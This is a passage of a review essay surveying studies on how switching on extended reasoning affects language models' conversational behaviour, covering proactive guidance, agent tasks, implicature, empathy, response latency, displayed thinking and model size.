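Prompting may also exaggerate the harm, because the 17 models were ordinary chat models, the kind that Bhaskar and colleagues saw do worse when told to think first. As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose having the model reason as the character would, which assumes that the kind of reasoning matters.

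### Plans that arrive all at once

An assistant sometimes has to lead a conversation, for example when it checks on a user who wanted to cut down on video games. *ProactiveEval* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill in two parts. First, the model reads about a user and their situation, then writes a goal with a few steps towards it. In the second part, it receives a goal and steps, opens a conversation and tries to persuade the user in at most six turns. GPT-4o played the user, at three levels of agreeableness, and also graded both parts from 1 to 10. The grade for the conversation covered tone and naturalness as well as progress towards the goal.

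Six of the 22 models ran with reasoning both off and on, which gives a same-model comparison across 328 situations:

| Model | Planning, off → on | Guiding the user, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.05 → 6.51 | 8.50 → 8.38 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.91 → 6.70 | 8.61 → 8.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.67 → 6.98 | 8.61 → 8.55 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.43 → 6.81 | 8.55 → 8.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.25 → 6.52 | 8.34 → 8.43 |
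| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.39 → 7.40 | 9.01 → 8.95 |

Planning improved in all six models, though only slightly in Claude. Guidance got worse in five, but never by more than 0.19 points. When the researchers repeated the evaluation three times for two other models, the guidance scores had standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.21, so any single decline could be noise. Declines in five of the six models suggest a real effect but don't establish one.

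The researchers also counted how many of the planned steps each message contained. In one situation, a user overspends on impulse and finds budgeting tedious. The plan is to acknowledge the struggle, introduce some flexible methods, show the benefits and then offer a simple way to start. A tactful assistant would begin with the first step and wait for an answer. Qwen models packed more steps into each message with reasoning on, and the difference was largest in the opening message. DeepSeek's reasoning model did the same, compared with its ordinary chat model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced their steps gradually with or without reasoning.

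Liu, Wan and colleagues aptly call these messages pushy. The fault is in their pacing, so even a friendly message can be pushy. The model's focus seems to carry over into the conversation, which it appears to treat as a list of steps to get through. Reasoning does not inevitably produce this behaviour, since Gemini and Claude do not show it.

The reasoning models also wrote some messages that no person would send. A few began with a label such as "sub-target 1", and others contained several turns of dialogue at once, as though the user had already answered. These failures of naturalness probably have little to do with a formal register. Every model received the sub-targets in its instructions, with reasoning on or off, so a model that printed the label was copying its instructions into the reply. The researchers suspect that reasoning weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, and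 they found that models that scored higher on a separate instruction-following test also tended to guide users better.

Reasoning improved one aspect of tone. Models often opened a persuasive conversation with "sounds like...", which is odd when the user has not yet spoken, but they did this less often with reasoning on. Some reasoning models also did better with the least agreeable users, writing them longer messages with more personal advice and examples. Users who keep saying no may need the planning that reasoning allows more than willing users do.

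### Agents that leave things out

A customer named Isabella wants to return several items to an online shop and cancel a garden hose she has just ordered. The shop can only cancel the whole order, which contains other things, and she would keep it if she knew this. One version of the assistant warns her, and she changes her mind. The other version thinks first, then summarises her requests and asks her to confirm them, which she does, and the task fails.

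In *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) trace many failures to omissions of this kind. They tested agents, which are models that can take actions such as changing a booking as well as talk, in a simulated shop, an airline and a phone assistant. In the main experiment, they ran six models with and without a "think" function, which the agent had to call to write down its next step before every reply or action. When they had to think, all six models completed fewer tasks in the shop and five completed fewer at the airline, where DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 54% to 58%. GPT-4.1 fell only from 69.0% to 68.1% in the shop, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 58% to 20% at the airline.

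The experiment compares each model with and without the function, but the function is an extra requirement, not a reasoning mode. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already reason without it, so for them the experiment measures the effect of a second round of thinking in an unfamiliar format.

To explain the losses, Li and colleagues looked at what the agents told users. Every model wrote fewer replies of at least 150 tokens when it had to think. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 1.24 per task without the function and 0.40 with it, and GPT-4o went from 0.64 to 0.12. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 split the replies into single statements and mark which ones gave the user information. It found fewer informative statements with the function for nearly every model. A human annotator who checked 20 of DeepSeek's conversations also found a decline, from 47.1 informative statements per conversation to 37.8. GPT-4.1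 had counted 32.5 instead of 37.8, so the automatic count probably overstates the effect.

The agents' written thoughts offer some support for the idea that their focus carries over into their replies. In a sample of these thoughts, more than half of the GPT models' statements were plans for what to do next, and the rest were about what the user wanted or what the records showed. An agent focused on its next action could easily leave out details of the order that the customer can't see. But withholding information cannot explain all of the losses, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the largest ones and the number of long replies it wrote hardly changed.

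In a second version of the experiment, the agents wrote a short thought as ordinary text before each action, rather than through a function call. Li and colleagues describe the trend as similar, but their results are mixed, which casts more doubt on the general claim. Across seven models, each tested in the shop and at the airline, thinking raised the success rate in seven cases, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. The function call may therefore have caused some of the damage in the main experiment, because it interrupts the conversation in a way that a sentence of text does not.

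Li and colleagues also report that a short instruction telling agents to interact actively and disclose as much as possible raised success rates by one to three points on average in the three models they tried. GPT-4o's rate in the shop rose from 64.0% to 67.0%. They present this as evidence that introversion is correctable. But the starting scores in the shop are identical to those of the agents without the think function, so the instruction seems to have improved agents that were not introverted. It may well help agents with the think function too, but these figures do not show that.

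Terse replies are nearly the opposite of what people usually mean by stilted, and they might improve casual conversation. In one of the phone tasks, a user asks, "Christmas Day when?" The agent that thinks first gives the date, and the user thanks it and leaves. The other agent explains that the Wi-Fi is off, gives the date anyway and offers to turn the Wi-Fi on and check. The longer reply scores better on the benchmark because the user wanted to know how many days were left but hadn't said so. A listener would probably find the shorter reply more natural. Since chat models tend to over-explain, a habit of brevity could help in small talk but still cause serious problems when a user needs to cancel an order.

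### Taking "some" literally

When someone reports that some students passed an exam, most listeners conclude that some failed, even though the sentence would still be true if every student had passed. Listeners reason that a speaker who knew everyone had passed would have said "all". Linguists call this kind of inference an implicature. The word "or" also leads to one, as when a person offered soup or salad assumes they can't have both.

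Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, tested whether reasoning changes how models understand such words. A typical item gives a speaker's sentence, "Some boys play", and asks whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the everyday reading and "no" the literal one. For each model, the researchers calculated the share of answers that took the everyday reading,

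$$R=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I} r_i$$

where $I$ is the set of items and $r_i$ is the share of the model's answers to item $i$ that took the everyday reading. The effect of reasoning is the difference

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{on}}-R_{\text{off}}$$

so a negative number means that the model became more literal. The weights stay fixed, which makes this a same-model comparison. Where a model has no off switch, the researchers inserted an empty thinking block or compared its highest effort setting with its lowest.

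Of 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both. Four moved the other way, five showed no significant change, and one became more literal only when the question called for a yes or no. A selection shows how large the shifts can be, in percentage points:

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
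| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | +26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7 | −22.2 | +10.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 |

The last column gives the change in accuracy on a different kind of implicature. If a detective asks whether a burglar left fingerprints and the burglar replies, "I wore gloves", the reply means no only because of the context. Models generally got better at these with reasoning, although among the six in the table only the gains of 26.0 and 10.5 points are statistically significant. Qwen3-8B also improved by 17.5 points on another set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. Reasoning therefore seems to help when the meaning has to be worked out from the situation, and to hurt when a word has a strict logical definition that the model can check.

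Several models do not fit the pattern. In DeepSeek-V4, turning reasoning on made the everyday reading of "some" more common by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in Flash. Granite-3.3 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B also moved towards the everyday reading in the yes-or-no format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in that format but moved slightly the other way when given three options. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newer models, shifted less than most of its predecessors, and its reading of "some" did not change at medium effort.

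Kou and colleagues cut a model's reasoning off at various points and made it answer from there. Qwen3-8B took the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens, and 1.1% by the end of its reasoning. In about two thirds of its traces, the model would have given the everyday answer at some early point but gave the literal one at the end. In larger models such as Qwen3-32B, the rate fell without rising first. The researchers describe a model as first entertaining the everyday reading and later canceling it, apparently once it begins checking what the sentence strictly entails.

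Deliberation seems to move people toward the everyday reading of "some" as "some but not all", the opposite of its effect on most of these models. When adults are told that some elephants are mammals, those who reject the sentence because all elephants are mammals take longer to answer than those who accept it. Adults also reject it less often under time pressure. Some psychologists contest these findings, but if they are right, they count against treating the jam experiment as a general model of what deliberation does.

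How much the model reasons matters as much as whether it does. Limiting Qwen3-8B to 128 tokens of reasoning raised its everyday readings of "some" by 37.2 points over no reasoning, and they fell below the no-reasoning level only when the limit exceeded 512 tokens. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports something similar for questions about what other people know and believe. Long reasoning was associated with wrong answers, moderate reasoning did best, and capping the number of tokens helped. Kou and colleagues deliberately used the early answer for questions about what a speaker meant by "some" or "or". On one difficult set, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 20.5%, which is still low.

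To a user, the fault would look like a misunderstanding. Someone who writes that some of the tests failed may get advice, in relaxed prose, that allows for all of them having failed. Nobody has yet shown how often this happens in real chats. The models in the experiment chose between fixed options, and when the researchers tried having language models classify free-form answers instead, the best one agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa of 0.57). Both readings are legitimate, so a literal answer is not exactly a mistake, and a user reporting on software might want the assistant to consider the worse case.

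Reasoning was more helpful in other tests of social understanding. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, includes some that a model will get wrong if it takes a remark literally and ignores the social situation. Extra reasoning helped with these because the model could reconsider its first, literal interpretation. It hurt on questions about simple physics and on trick questions about the scope of a word, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first intuition.

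## The view that reasoning barely changes how a conversation feels

Most of the faults that critics blame on reasoning are faults of understanding or focus, such as taking "some" literally or leaving out a fact about an order. Other researchers think reasoning mostly changes what a model keeps track of, and that people hardly notice a difference in the conversation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Enjoy Your Talk*, after finding that reasoning helped models follow a user's intentions without improving "perceived interaction quality".

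The evidence for this view is mostly tests that found no difference. Such a result can mean that reasoning doesn't affect how a conversation feels, or that the test was too crude to detect an effect.

### A claim and its withdrawal

Huang and colleagues first blamed reasoning for poor advice restraint and later withdrew the claim. They had some grounds for it, because reasoning models from three developers scored well below the models they were compared with. Besides o3's deficit against GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 points below DeepSeek-V3.2, and GLM-Z1-9B scored 2.74 below GLM-4-9B. But GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also much newer than the reasoning models they beat, and newer models usually did better on this measure.

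Huang and colleagues changed their minds because of 11 same-model tests, which used about 25 matched scenarios per model. GPT-5.5 played someone facing grief, loneliness or a similar difficulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the replies. With reasoning, restraint rose in five models and fell in six. The three significant gains were 0.33 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.51 for Qwen3.5-27B. Huang and colleagues now list reasoning among the things that don't reliably affect restraint.

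The average change was +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57, so an average harm of more than about a fifth of a point is unlikely. But the change varied between models, so developers would still have to test their own. Two gained more than a full point, and if the overall average is unweighted, the other eight lost about 0.14 points on average.

Other changes affected restraint much more. It fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, a drop that is easy to attribute to reasoning because only GPT-5 reasons. But a reasoning model can hold back advice when asked to. When the researchers told GPT-5 to reflect and validate feelings, and to advise only if asked, its score rose by 3.46 points, above GPT-4.1's usual level. The rise was 1.67 and 1.50 points when scored by two judges from other model families, still about nine times the average effect of reasoning.

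Other reports that reasoning models talk badly to people in distress have the same problem. *Reasoning Is Not All You Need* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier reasoning models were below par at patient-centred communication in simulated mental health conversations. This is a useful warning about those models, but they might do just as badly with reasoning off.

### Reading the user and answering the user

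Gong and colleagues tested 17 models in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated user. At each turn, the model labelled the user's stated intent, latent intent (what the user wants but has not said) and emotion, and wrote a reply from a separate prompt. The researchers compared the model's labels with the simulator's. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each reply for empathy and for human-likeness, which included colloquial wording and conversational rhythm.

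Two of the models, both from Google's Gemma 4 family, ran both with and without reasoning. They talked to two sets of simulated users. One set came from PersonaMem-v2, a benchmark that describes people in free-form paragraphs, and the other from Nemotron-Personas, which gives structured demographic profiles. All figures below are out of 100.

| Measure | Users | Gemma-4-31B, off → on | Gemma-4-26B, off → on |
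|---|---|---|---|
| Latent intent labelled correctly | PersonaMem-v2 | 30.4 → 77.0 | 27.8 → 77.5 |
| | Nemotron | 33.5 → 41.9 | 28.2 → 48.5 |
| Emotion labelled correctly | PersonaMem-v2 | 13.8 → 71.6 | 14.1 → 72.8 |
| | Nemotron | 33.7 → 33.2 | 29.9 → 39.3 |
| Empathy | PersonaMem-v2 | 69.5 → 68.7 | 66.7 → 70.5 |
| | Nemotron | 72.3 → 72.2 | 73.5 → 71.5 |
| Human-likeness | PersonaMem-v2 | 88.7 → 86.6 | 87.1 → 89.1 |
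| | Nemotron | 87.9 → 88.3 | 89.3 → 90.6 |

With the PersonaMem-v2 users, reasoning more than doubled the models' accuracy on latent intent, while empathy and human-likeness rose or fell by less than four points. A model can apparently get much better at inferring what a user wants without sounding any warmer. However, the experiment tests inferring intent and writing replies separately, and it leaves the intent labels out of the prompt for the reply, so the models may infer intent well only when asked to.

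The size of the jump is also a little suspicious. Gong and colleagues suggest that the Nemotron profiles reveal the latent intent, while the PersonaMem-v2 paragraphs require the models to infer it. If so, labelling should have been easier with the Nemotron users, but the models with reasoning did far worse on them. Without reasoning, the models labelled only 14% of emotions correctly on PersonaMem-v2, not far above the 7% they would get by guessing among 15 labels. Reasoning may have fixed some simpler problem, such as failing to follow the labelling instructions after a long description.

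The flat empathy scores also have a weakness, because the judge scored most models about the same. On the Nemotron users, 15 of the 17 models scored between 69 and 78 for empathy, and Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemma-4-31B at 72.3. A judge that can't separate those two would probably miss a modest difference between two settings of Gemma. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged a small sample of the same conversations, its empathy score was 61 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31 points higher for Gemini 3 Flash. A difference in strictness alone can't explain such uneven shifts.

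A model's skill at labelling intent also had little to do with whether its conversations succeeded. On PersonaMem-v2, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite labelled latent intent correctly 7.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing randomly among the eight labels. Yet the judge decided the model had helped users reach their goal in 88.6% of conversations.

### Advice from a spiritual companion

In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) ask whether an assistant is good company for a Muslim who brings it a personal problem. In one of their 140 scenarios, a colleague keeps taking credit for the user's work, and the user wants help writing a message to tell the rest of the team. After the first reply, the user pushes back, for example by asking the assistant to leave religion out of it or saying that the assistant would help if it cared.

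Two LLM judges compare the reply with Islamic texts on the relevant virtue and score it from −1 to +1. Replies at the top of the scale are labelled "Perfume" and those at the bottom "Burns", after a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that likens a good companion to a perfume seller and a bad one to a man working the bellows, who may burn your clothes.

Kadous and Olsen switched reasoning on in three models, with 840 conversations for each. The last column shows a separate test in which they told the model that the user was a practising Muslim.

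| Model | Usual setting | Reasoning switched on | Usual setting, told the user's faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.34 | −0.30 | +0.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | −0.18 | −0.17 | +0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.65 |

Reasoning changed the scores by at most 0.04, well within the margin of error, and the models gave way to pressure about as often as before. Telling them the user's faith raised the scores by 0.43 to 0.60. Kadous and Olsen conclude that the models failed to recognise whom they were advising, and that more reasoning doesn't help when this happens. The two Gemma models in the previous experiment got better at reading the user, but their prompt had instructed them to do this.

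These results reflect the content of advice more than its tone. Under the scoring rules, a warm, beautifully written reply that approves of something forbidden gets the lowest score, so reasoning could have made the replies warmer or stiffer without changing the results much.

### Differences that show up only across many replies

The interview study by De Timmerman and colleagues had two parts, and reasoning mattered much more in one than in the other. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked excerpts from interviews with speakers of African American English for certain grammatical features, such as the missing verb in "she fun". The researchers scored it with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Reasoning raised the score from 0.62 to 0.84, mainly by reducing false alarms.

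In the second part, the model wrote the next turn of the interview. The rater slightly preferred turns written with reasoning, but the preference was not significant, and 31 of the 70 pairs were ties.

The model also wrote 50 versions of every turn in each setting, and these did differ. With reasoning, 5.0% of the generated turns contained at least one of five dialect features, compared with 7.1% without reasoning and 14% of the turns that people had spoken. The versions written with reasoning also resembled one another more closely, with an average Self-BLEU of 0.82 against 0.71. Reasoning seems to have made the model's dialogue more standard and more repetitive, which is part of what critics mean by stilted.

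A rater who sees one reply at a time can't notice that 50 replies are nearly alike, but someone who talks to the same assistant every day might. This is a problem for most of the evidence behind the third view, because judges usually score single replies or short conversations.

De Timmerman and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code may push reasoning models towards standard English. It isn't clear that users would mind, because the rater did not speak African American English, and in earlier work the researchers cite, speakers of the dialect liked chatbots less the more of its features the chatbots used.

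### What people vote for

LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks some models both with and without reasoning. A January 2026 copy of its *Leaderboard Overview* gives each model a main rank and seven others. The last column below shows how many of the eight ranks were better with reasoning.

| Model | Main rank with reasoning | Main rank without | Ranks better with reasoning |
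|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4th | 5th | 4 of 8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2nd | 6th | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3rd | 7th (minimal reasoning) | 4 of 8 |

Reasoning improved the main rank of all three models, but ranks can make small differences look large. LLM Stats' *LMArena Text Leaderboard* lists the underlying scores for Grok 4.1 as 1483 with reasoning and 1465 without. Under the Elo formula, which turns a gap in scores into a chance of winning, the reasoning version should win a vote between the two with probability

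$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{(1465-1483)/400}}\approx 0.526$$

If ties are left out, voters would therefore prefer the reasoning version about 53 times in 100. They bring all kinds of requests to the site, so even this small lead may come from difficult questions rather than conversation.

These ranks are nearly a year old, and the entries have changed since. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), from the same site under its current name, records that Claude Sonnet 5.5 joined the text leaderboard in October at an effort level called "xhigh". Votes on entries like this can show whether people prefer more reasoning to less, which is a different question from whether they prefer any reasoning at all.

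Votes also depend on how an answer appears on the screen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a voting site run by the French Ministry of Culture. When a visitor's question repeated an earlier one, the site randomly chose whether to generate a fresh answer, which appeared word by word, or show a stored answer from the same model all at once. The same text won 57% of decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. This effect is far larger than the gap of a few points between the two versions of Grok.

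### When the switch does not stop the reasoning

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often models still reason in the visible answer when reasoning is switched off or at its lowest setting. They asked six models different kinds of questions and had GPT-5.5 check the text before each final answer for explicit steps of inference. These steps appeared in about 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions, and nearly all answers to open-ended mathematics problems. Telling the models to answer without any reasoning cut the share for mathematics problems to 62%, but accuracy on those problems also fell, by about 15 points in the models that could switch reasoning off completely.

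The format of a question affects how often a model reasons visibly, even when the content stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-32B. The model reasoned visibly 37% of the time when it only had to check whether a proposed answer was correct, and 90% of the time when it had to produce the answer itself.

It could be a serious problem for the third view if a model reasons in both settings, because a same-model comparison will then find little difference even if reasoning has a large effect. A model can also reason in neither setting. For example, Gemini spent no reasoning tokens on the interview turns until the researchers set a fixed budget.

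The problem may be smaller in conversation for two reasons. First, Lei and colleagues tested questions with correct answers, and replying to someone who is lonely requires less working out in the text. Second, the switch clearly had an effect in several of the models above. Turning reasoning on more than doubled Gemma's accuracy on latent intent and greatly improved Gemini's detection of dialect. In JaleesBench, Gemma solved a well-known reasoning puzzle only with reasoning on. These results are reassuring but incomplete, since two of them come from labelling tasks, and the switch seems to work best when the possible answers are fixed. A researcher could resolve the question by counting the replies that contain visible reasoning in each setting.

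### The wait before the reply

Reasoning makes users wait, which can change how they judge a reply. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for tasks such as inventing a slogan or improving a letter to a friend. The first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group, and the rest followed at the same speed for everyone. GPT-4o does not produce private reasoning, so the delay was artificial.

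People who waited two seconds rated the replies less thoughtful than people who waited nine or 20 seconds did, and less useful than people who waited nine did. Many took the pause as a sign that the model was deliberating, though some with long waits grew frustrated or began to doubt the system. The delay didn't change how people used the assistant. Tan told WSN, New York University's student newspaper, that designers who wanted a model to seem more powerful "could just make it slow".

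A reasoning model might therefore get credit in a live test just for being slow. But Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in more than 324,000 conversations on the French site. They looked at answers that arrived late because a provider's servers were busy, and their estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Visitors to the site compared two answers side by side, whereas Tan's participants saw one at a time.

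The votes did not capture how waiting affected whether users continued the conversation. Each doubling of the first wait lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 22%. UniDial-EvalKit's figures for Qwen imply that reasoning can make a reply take about five times as long to finish. If delays from reasoning have the same effect as delays from busy servers, that would lower the chance of a second question by about three points. Tan's participants had tasks to complete and could not leave, which may explain why delay had no effect on their behaviour.

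People seem less patient with delays in spoken conversation. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that delays reduced trust in spoken virtual agents and made people less willing to continue. Of the 54 participants, 25 said they chose their favourite agent mainly because it responded quickly, and 22 said they chose their least favourite because it responded slowly.

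A model can shorten the delay before it replies by reasoning while the user is still writing. Wang and colleagues had a model guess several things the user might say next and reason about each in advance. When the real message arrived, the model kept whatever reasoning still applied and continued from there. In a simulated medical consultation, this cut Qwen3.6-27B's average delay from 2.56 to 1.43 seconds with no loss of accuracy. The method works best when the user's next message is easy to predict, so casual conversation would probably benefit least.

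### Thinking on display

Some chatbots show users a version of their thinking, and this can affect how people feel about the reply that follows. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. Two groups saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds before the chatbot's suggestion. One group read promises of empathy and a safe space, and the other read promises of expert, evidence-based guidance. A third group saw no panel.

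GPT-4o wrote the panel's text in response to a separate prompt, so the panel did not show real reasoning. The instructions for the suggestion itself were the same in all three groups. The researchers had tried GPT-5 but found it too slow for a flowing conversation.

| Rating | Empathic panel | Expert panel | No panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (out of 100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Understanding and trust (out of 100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
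| Warmth (out of 7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Wish to talk again (out of 7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

Compared with no panel, the empathic panel significantly raised perceived empathy and warmth, and the expert panel significantly raised understanding and trust. People's wish to talk again did not differ significantly. The group without a panel also had no five-second pause, so the wait may explain some of these effects. It can't explain all of them, because the two panels lasted equally long and people who saw the empathic one rated the chatbot as more emotionally responsive.

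The panel raised perceived empathy by about ten points, although the chatbot produced its suggestions the same way with or without it. When Gong and colleagues switched on real reasoning, empathy scores moved by less than four points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different scales, and people judged one while a language model judged the other. Still, it suggests that what a product shows while the model is thinking may matter more to users than how reasoning changes the wording.

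The display can also backfire. Some participants read the empathic panel, expected a more caring and personal reply, and were disappointed by an ordinary suggestion. Others found the sympathy patronising or fake, particularly if they saw the chatbot as a tool. One complained of getting "a pop psych opinion" when they only wanted a direct response.

### Filling the pause in speech

A speech system can't rely on a panel, and silence may make it seem broken. Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, describe a system built at Meta that talks while it reasons. The main model reasons silently while a much smaller one produces short spoken updates. The first update comes as soon as the user finishes speaking and serves the same purpose as "let me think", but mentions the actual request. Later updates come when the main model reaches a preliminary conclusion,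 or when the system has run out of things to say but is still reasoning.

If the reasoning finishes early, the system finishes the update it is speaking and cancels any it has not yet turned into speech. It then adds the spoken updates to the main model's text so that the final answer doesn't contradict them. Ao and colleagues report much less silence than in a system that reasons before speaking, with similar accuracy. They tested the system on reasoning problems and factual questions, and note that spoken updates may be unnecessary or even undesirable in short exchanges.

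## Whether the effect depends on model size

Another proposal is that extended reasoning improves the conversational quality of small models but makes large ones less natural and fluent. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, so an 8B model has 8 billion parameters. If this were true, developers could leave reasoning on in small assistants and turn it off in large ones.

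No published study seems to report both that reasoning improves smaller models' conversation and that it makes larger models less natural. There is fairly good evidence of the first effect in one 9B model. The evidence for the second is weak and inconsistent, and almost nobody has tested fluency.

### The closest match

*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the claim. Each model played a human character in 100 private-message conversations in Chinese with a fixed partner model, and chose what to write and when to send each message. A model that admitted to being an AI automatically failed that conversation.

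No human raters took part. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, went through one checklist for every message and a second for the whole conversation. To score well on naturalness, a message had to be colloquial, without formal connecting words or the tone of an assistant. Concision covered over-explaining and filler, and rhythm covered how the model split up its messages. Four models ran with reasoning off and on, with these scores out of 100:

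| Model | Naturalness | Concision | Rhythm | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.4 → 94.8 | 83.7 → 94.1 | 81.2 → 92.5 | 62.2 → 78.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.6 → 95.9 | 97.0 → 93.7 | 96.8 → 92.1 | 85.2 → 96.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 95.0 → 95.6 | 94.9 → 90.1 | 94.9 → 88.9 | 84.9 → 89.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 98.2 → 98.5 | 98.6 → 98.9 | 98.5 → 98.3 | 91.7 → 94.4 |

The 9B model improved on every measure, which is consistent with the claim. Among the larger models, naturalness fell only in the 27B, by less than a point. Concision and rhythm fell by three to six points in the 27B and 35B models but hardly changed in the largest. The checklists had no separate score for fluency.

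The score for the whole conversation rose at every model size. The 27B model's score for consistency, which includes remembering facts and not repeating questions, rose from 66.7 to 90.2. A person chatting with it would probably notice that its messages were a little long, but that it kept track of what they had said.

Size may not explain the difference between these models. The two that lost concision and rhythm are from the Qwen3.6 generation, while the other two are from Qwen3.5. The model with "A3B" in its name uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. By that measure it is the smallest of the four, yet it lost the most. The judge was also one of the models tested.

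### Other evidence from conversation

Some results already described give mixed evidence on model size. In the role-playing tests by Feng and colleagues, the one model whose human-likeness rose sharply with reasoning had only 1.5 billion parameters, which fits the claim. But a 7B model from the same family lost more than GPT-4 Turbo did. In ProactiveEval, the Qwen3 models' small losses when guiding a user showed no clear trend between 8 and 235 billion parameters.

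Larger models often show no loss from reasoning. Reasoning barely changed the advice that Kadous and Olsen scored, and Gong and colleagues found no consistent change in empathy or human-likeness. De Timmerman and colleagues found a slight, non-significant preference for Gemini's turns with reasoning.

Bhaskar and colleagues found that reasoning helped an 8B model and hurt a 70B one, but they had trained only the 8B model to reason in chat. Lack of training explains the 70B model's result better than size does, because the 8B model in *Thinking LLMs* also did worse with reasoning before such training.

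The other is *ThinkPatterns-21k* (2025), which compares formats of reasoning. It reports that models under 30B could benefit from structured reasoning, while 32B models did better with unstructured reasoning. This finding concerns how a model should reason, so it doesn't show that reasoning helps small models and hurts large ones. An unstructured monologue worked well at most sizes.

Small models can write more natural dialogue when they work in stages. Leong and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, tested this with TinyLlama and Llama-2-7B, two old, small models. The model drafted a reply and checked whether it fitted the conversation, starting again up to five times if it didn't. It then rewrote the reply to be more engaging, and again to be more natural. On an automatic measure of naturalness with a maximum of 1, TinyLlama rose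 from 0.63 to 0.81 and Llama-2-7B from 0.70 to 0.88. Llama-2-70B scored 0.86 when it replied directly.

Five annotators also preferred Llama-2-7B's reworked replies to its direct ones in 59% of comparisons, with 22% ties, though they judged overall quality rather than naturalness. The automatic measure is not fully independent of the method, because Leong and Lee also used it to choose the examples of natural replies in their prompts.

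Leong and Lee's prompt chaining differs from extended reasoning because each stage had its own instructions and examples. They did not test it on the 70B model, so the experiment can't show that small models benefit more. The two small models gained exactly the same amount, despite their difference in size.

The closest evidence on fluency comes from a task in which models filled in the missing part of a story. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) reports that prompts to reason gave modest gains across the ten largest models. The passages became richer in content, with little improvement in surface fluency. These results don't suggest that reasoning makes large models less fluent, but the task didn't test conversation.

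### Why size might matter

There are at least three explanations for why reasoning might help small models more, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Small models | Large models | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models have more to gain | Large gains | Small gains | Models with equal starting scores should gain equally, whatever their size |
| Large models already plan as they write | Gains | Little change | Reasoning should start to help large models when the conversation gets harder |
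| Scores near the ceiling can only fall | Gains or losses | Losses | The losses should shrink when people choose between two replies |

The story-writing study's preferred explanation is that large models already plan. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, suggests something similar. Reasoning clearly improved its 8B judges but helped the larger ones little, and the paper describes those larger judges as having already internalised the skill.

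Neither of the first two explanations predicts that large models will get worse. The usual argument that reasoning makes replies stilted doesn't explain the difference between small and large models either, since a small model's reply also continues from its reasoning. The ceiling explanation can account for both the improvement in small models and the decline in large ones, even if reasoning has the same effect on every model.

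Suppose readers score replies from 1 to 5. In every model, reasoning makes 60% of replies one point better and 40% one point worse. A small model whose replies all score 3 will then average

$$0.6\times 4+0.4\times 2=3.2$$

which is a gain of 0.2.

A large model starts with 90 replies at 5 and 10 at 4, for an average of 4.9. Of the 90 top replies, 54 get better but stay at 5, because there is no higher mark, and 36 fall to 4. Of the other ten, six rise to 5 and four fall to 3. The new average is

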